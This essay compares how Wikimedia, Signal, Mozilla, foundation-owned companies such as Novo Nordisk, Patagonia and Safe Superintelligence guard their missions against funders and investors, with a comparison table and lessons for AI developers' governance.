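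The Wikimedia Foundation adopted a policy in May 2025 that limits commercial income to 30 per cent of revenue. If other income stayed at about $197 million, commercial sales could grow to $84 million, ten times what the data service earns now, before reaching that limit. The policy also gives trustees a chance to review unusual contracts before anyone signs them, usually within seven business days. But it lets customers stay anonymous, so outsiders may not know whose influence to look for. The foundation can also rewrite the policy.

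The limit may matter sooner if donations fall. According to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, a University of Washington paper found that Google's AI summaries had reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 per cent. Google disputes the measure. People who read a summary of an article on Google don't see a donation banner, so the companies that pay for the data may be reducing the income that keeps the foundation independent of them. In its 2026–27 plan, the Wikimedia Foundation responds by growing both the data service and the Wikimedia Endowment, a long-term investment fund. The Endowment has been a separate charity since September 2023, according to Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025), in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*.

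So far, the Wikimedia Foundation has not simply taken whatever position would earn it the most from AI companies. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a brief the foundation submitted in a copyright case. In it, the foundation accepts that companies may train models on copied pages without permission. This gives up a claim that might have been worth money, though perhaps not much, since the articles were already free to reuse. The foundation also argues that a chatbot which fetches a page to answer a question must obey the page's licence, which for Wikipedia means crediting it. That argument could help sell the foundation's data service, but it also protects the volunteers, who gave their work away on the condition that it be credited.

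### Signal has little to sell

Signal is a free messaging service that carries no advertising and encrypts conversations so that not even Signal can read them. At first it lacked the means to register as a charity, so from 2016 the Freedom of the Press Foundation collected donations for it. In 2018 Brian Acton, who had sold WhatsApp to Facebook and left after the quarrel over revenue, put in $50 million and helped set up the nonprofit Signal Foundation. Filings later showed more than $105 million in interest-free loans from him, due in 2068.

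Signal collects very little information about its users, so it has little of the data that an organisation in its position would normally be tempted to sell. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could hand over only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. A new manager who wanted to sell advertising would first have to redesign the service to collect more data, and outside experts who read the app's published code would probably notice.

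For about a year up to April 2021, Signal did not update the public copy of its server code, so outsiders could not see the changes it was making. During that time it was building a payments feature that used MobileCoin, a cryptocurrency that Signal's chief executive, Moxie Marlinspike, had advised on. The feature didn't weaken the encryption, but many users thought it had nothing to do with private messaging and looked like a favour to a friend's business.

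Signal's bigger problem is money. In a 2023 post quoted in hidde.blog's *Costs of running Signal*, Signal estimated that it would need about $50 million a year by 2025 and said it was spending some $6 million a year just on the text messages that confirm new users' phone numbers. In 2024 it had revenue of about $29.4 million and expenses of nearly $38 million, and reserves covered much of the difference, according to Think Insights' *Signal's Nonprofit Privacy Model*. It has several large funders, none of which provides half of its revenue, according to Impala's *Signal Technology Foundation*.

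In September 2025 Signal introduced its first paid feature, which stores a larger backup of a user's messages for $1.99 a month. Closing the 2024 gap would take about 360,000 subscribers, not counting the cost of storage. This is a promising source of income because it comes from the people Signal exists to serve, who are paying for more of the service they already use. But until enough of them subscribe, Signal's independence from customers depends on the continued goodwill of a few rich people.

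### Mozilla and its largest customer

The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, whose stated purpose is to keep the internet open to everyone, owns all of Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. No investor can demand dividends or sell the company, and Firefox's code is public. On paper, Mozilla's purpose looks about as safe as Wikimedia's.

The difference between these organisations is who pays them. Google pays Mozilla to be Firefox's default search engine, and ITPro's *Mozilla heavily reliant on Google revenue* reported that this contract supplied about 85 per cent of Mozilla's income in 2006. According to Fortune (2024), the share was still about 86 per cent in the 2021–22 accounts, or $510 million of $593 million. Mozilla has tried hard to find other income, but its revenue from subscriptions and advertising fell from $75.7 million in 2022 to $64.8 million in 2023 (Mozilla Foundation).

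Margiovanni, a blogger, calls Firefox Google's "antitrust insurance policy", because Google can point to it as proof that people have a choice of browser. This is a plausible reason for Google to keep paying, but it does not show that Google has a say in the product. Firefox has features that Google can hardly have wanted. In 2019 it began to block many advertisers' tracking cookies by default, years before Google gave up on a similar plan for Chrome, and it still supports powerful ad blockers that Chrome no longer allows.

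Google's money seems to have had more effect on what Mozilla asks of governments. When Judge Mehta was deciding how to remedy Google's search monopoly in 2025, a Mozilla executive testified that banning Google's payments to Mozilla might put Firefox out of business. The judge let the payments continue but banned exclusive deals. In August 2026 Mozilla warned again that a ban on payments could force it and other independent browser makers out of the market (TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026)). Mozilla may well be right, and losing Firefox would leave people with less choice. Still, Mozilla was founded to keep the internet open, and it now argues that a monopolist should be allowed to keep paying it.

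Mozilla's attempts to depend less on Google have upset its users too. In February 2025 it published terms of use that seemed to give it a broad licence to whatever people typed into Firefox, and it removed a promise never to sell their data. After protests, it rewrote the terms within days. It explained that some laws define "selling" data very broadly, and that it shares some information with partners to make its advertising profitable. The old promise was too simple for a company building an advertising business, and Mozilla changed it rather than give up that business.

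In December 2025 Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's new chief executive, said that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser", and many of its most loyal users said they didn't want one. Mozilla then promised a single switch to turn off every AI feature, and released it in early 2026. It now advertises "the option to say no to AI altogether" and describes its aim as a "double bottom line" of public benefit and sustainable business.

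Enzor-DeMeo also told *The Verge* that blocking ad blockers in Firefox could bring in another $150 million, but that he did not want to do it because it felt "off-mission". That is more than twice Mozilla's subscription and advertising income in 2023. The figure is his own estimate, and Mozilla might never have earned the money if enough users had left in response. Still, chief executives rarely say in public how much revenue they are turning down for the sake of a mission.

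Mozilla has savings, which most dependent organisations lack. Its net assets were about $1.3 billion at the end of 2023, roughly twice the $650 million it planned to spend in 2026. Mozilla also counts about 200 million monthly Firefox users, and $2.50 a year from each would replace Google's payments, but most would presumably switch browsers before paying anything. WhatsApp once charged about a dollar a year, but people had fewer free alternatives to it in 2012 than they have to Firefox now.

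### Companies that nobody can buy

Few businesses could fund themselves with donations or a rival's search payments. Foundation ownership is an older arrangement for companies that sell things at a profit. A founder gives the controlling shares to a foundation, which has no owners and must follow its charter. The foundation's board, which often picks its own successors, elects the company's directors, sometimes through a holding company. The Danish brewer Carlsberg works roughly this way. The profit-minded bidder in Hart and Zingales's model would fail to buy such a company, because a foundation can refuse to sell at any price, and many charters require it to refuse.

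Economists had reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, since nobody watching the managers gets rich from the profits. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has tested this in Denmark, where more than a thousand foundations own companies. In a 1996 study of the country's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992, he found no sign that foundation-owned ones were less profitable than the rest. He and Caspar Rose got a similar result in 2004 for companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange.

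Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues used Danish data to study owners' time horizons in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). Foundations kept their companies for longer than other owners did. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. They also survived longer. Campaigners for foundation ownership often quote figures from the research showing that about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies reach the age of 40, compared with about 10 per cent of others.

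The gap in survival rates probably overstates how much foundations help, because founders seldom give a foundation a company that is about to fail. Suppose 100 companies start, 60 fail within ten years, and the owners of ten survivors then set up foundations. Those ten will have a better survival record than the original 100 even if the foundations do nothing, because they had already lasted ten years. Researchers can compare companies of the same age and size, but they can't easily adjust for the kind of founder who gives a company away. Survival also doesn't show that a company has kept its purpose, since a brewery can last 150 years simply by being good at selling beer.

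*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) examined 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that those with greater "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the business, were more profitable. The distance may not be the cause, because successful companies may become more complicated and then acquire separate boards. If it is the cause, the OpenAI Foundation has adopted foundation ownership without the separation that seems to make it work, since most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Nobody seems to have studied whether managerial distance also helps a company stay faithful to its charter.

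Foundations rarely own companies in the United States, partly because of tax law. Since 1969, the law has generally barred a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 per cent of a business's voting stock. Congress made a narrow exception in 2018 for companies such as Newman's Own, a food business that gives all its profits to charity. Charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, can also avoid the limit if they qualify as public charities.

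### When the foundation wanted more sales

A foundation can also push a company towards the market. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, through a holding company, Novo Holdings, which has about 28 per cent of the shares but 77 per cent of the votes. Between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, Novo Nordisk's share price fell by more than half as the American company Eli Lilly overtook it in the market for obesity drugs.

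In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave. They had proposed adding some new members, but the foundation wanted a much more thorough change. The following month, shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company's board as well. Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, thought the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market.

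The foundation's statutes require it to provide a stable basis for the companies' business and research as well as to fund science and humanitarian work, so it was arguably doing its job when it replaced the board, and it would be wrong to call this drift. But it acted quickly and over commercial results, which suggests that foundation ownership may not shelter a company from commercial pressure. The foundation's grants depend on the company's profits, much as the OpenAI Foundation's depend on OpenAI's. Sørensen's double role also reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen associated with better performance.

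### Patagonia's trust

Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, wanted it to keep fighting environmental damage after his death. He thought a buyer might change its values and public shareholders would press for short-term profit. In September 2022 his family gave away the company, then worth about $3 billion. The voting shares, 2 per cent of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 per cent went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's dividends on environmental causes and may also give money to political campaigns. The company expected to pay out about $100 million a year.

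Patagonia's ownership split keeps the people who receive the money from running the company, and the trustees who have the votes get none of the profit. Holdfast could not vote out the directors to get bigger dividends, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation could vote out Novo Nordisk's directors, and did. Anthropic's trust rests on a similar idea, but Patagonia has no outside investors or employee shareholders to press for profit over its purpose.

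Patagonia also had an easier problem than most technology companies. It was already profitable, it did not need billions in new capital, and many of its customers buy its jackets partly because of its politics. Its main conflict is that making any jacket does some environmental harm, so it can raise more money for the planet by selling more products that damage it. A trust cannot settle how much the company should sell. The trust also has not yet been tested without Chouinard, who is still alive and whose family helps to guide it.

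### Safe Superintelligence has no customers yet

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), an AI developer, tried to avoid the problem by selling nothing. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Its only planned product was a safe AI system far cleverer than people. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) describes a plan to release nothing before that, so that short-term commercial pressure would not interfere.

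Two years later, SSI had kept to that plan (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever*). It had no revenue, and only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn (智东西, 2026, *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*). Even so, it had raised about $7 billion. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake, reportedly for another $5 billion, and SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

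In August investors began to hint that SSI's first model was about to appear. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) collected the rumours, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported them the same day. SSI seems not to have released the model by early December. Sutskever had already loosened the plan in a November 2025 interview, saying there was value in letting people see powerful AI before the final version. That is a respectable safety argument, and OpenAI used much the same one for its early products.

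Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross then left for Meta. But SSI has no customers, users or sales targets, so it hasn't had to choose between a customer's wishes and its purpose. OpenAI also promised, in 2019, to put off commercial products, but it kept that promise only until investors wanted proof that its technology could earn money. SSI's investors have been more patient, though this may be due more to the market for AI shares in 2025 and 2026 than to SSI itself.

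The pressure will probably come first from those investors, who valued SSI at about $32 billion in 2025 and will eventually want something that justifies the price. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips before its deal with Nvidia, which now supplies both money and computing, as Microsoft did for OpenAI. SSI has not publicised any trust, foundation or special class of shares that would help it refuse investors' demands. It has published no research, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing the safety work it was founded to do.

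### What the survivors have in common

| Organisation | Need for outside capital | Shares that insiders or investors can sell | Who pays | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia | Low | None | Mostly readers | Every edit, and whether pages carry advertising |
| Signal | Low | None | Users and some large donors | The app's code and its answers to courts |
| Mozilla | Low | None | Mostly Google | Firefox's code and Mozilla's accounts |
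| Novo Nordisk | Low, because profits pay for growth | Yes, but not the controlling stake | Health systems, insurers and patients | Sales, prices and the foundation's grants |
| Patagonia | Low | None since 2022 | Shoppers | Some of its giving and environmental reporting |
| Safe Superintelligence | Very high | Yes | Investors | Almost nothing |

Mozilla is the most useful comparison because it resembles Wikimedia in nearly everything except who funds it. Mozilla has had to defend Google's payments and withdraw a promise about data, and Wikimedia has done nothing comparable. This suggests that the source of funding matters even when there are no shareholders. But Firefox also competes with browsers from Google, Apple and Microsoft, while Wikipedia went two decades without a serious rival. Competition may explain much of the difference. If so, Wikipedia is entering a harder period now that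 chatbots answer the questions people used to look up.

Tradable shares endanger a company's purpose mainly when a shareholder wants to sell. Craigslist has ordinary shares but stayed mostly free because its two controlling owners wanted it to, and that protection lasts only while they keep control. Wikimedia, Signal and Patagonia are safer in this respect because their employees cannot become superstakeholders. An engineer who leaves Wikimedia takes her skills with her, but she has no stake that would gain value if the site sold advertising.

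An AI developer will find the condition on capital the hardest to meet. Wikimedia spends about as much in a year as Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. A charity can raise that much from its readers, but nobody has found a way to fund a leading AI model with small donations. Novo Nordisk shows that a company controlled by a foundation can be enormous if it is already profitable. But it grew over about a century, and an AI developer that funded its growth only from profits would quickly fall behind its rivals.

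It also helps if the promise is simple to check. Anyone can see whether a Wikipedia page has an advertisement on it, and a volunteer who sees one will tell the others within minutes. Checking Signal's promise not to read messages takes an expert, but many experts would be eager to expose a breach. "Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" is much harder for a critic to check. An AI developer could make narrower promises like Wikipedia's, such as never letting advertisers see conversations or always publishing an outside evaluator's report in full. These wouldn't cover the whole mission, but people would know when the company broke them.

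These examples don't show that an organisation with these features will last, because failures are much harder to find than successes such as Wikipedia. Ello, a social network that started in 2014, became a public benefit corporation whose charter banned advertising and the sale of users' data. It drew a rush of attention and raised several million dollars from investors, but it lost most of its users and went offline in 2023. Cohost, a small social network that also refused advertising, stopped taking posts in 2024 when it ran out of money. Both kept their promise not to carry advertising, but this was of little benefit to users once the sites were gone.

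Counting only survivors can make a feature look protective when it isn't. If 100 services without shareholders and 1,000 ordinary start-ups set out to serve the public, and five of the services and 50 of the start-ups lasted with their purpose intact, both groups would have a 5% success rate. A writer who knew only the five services would conclude that having no shareholders had protected their purpose. An organisation can also keep its purpose without achieving it, as Metaculus has found with forecasts that few officials use.

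Wikimedia also had a failure with Wikinews, which it launched in 2004 for volunteers to write news reports. Wikinews had the same owner, free licence and donors as Wikipedia, and no advertising. By late 2025 it had just over 700 active editors across 31 languages, and Oltrepier and colleagues reported that a task force had recommended closing it and archiving its pages.
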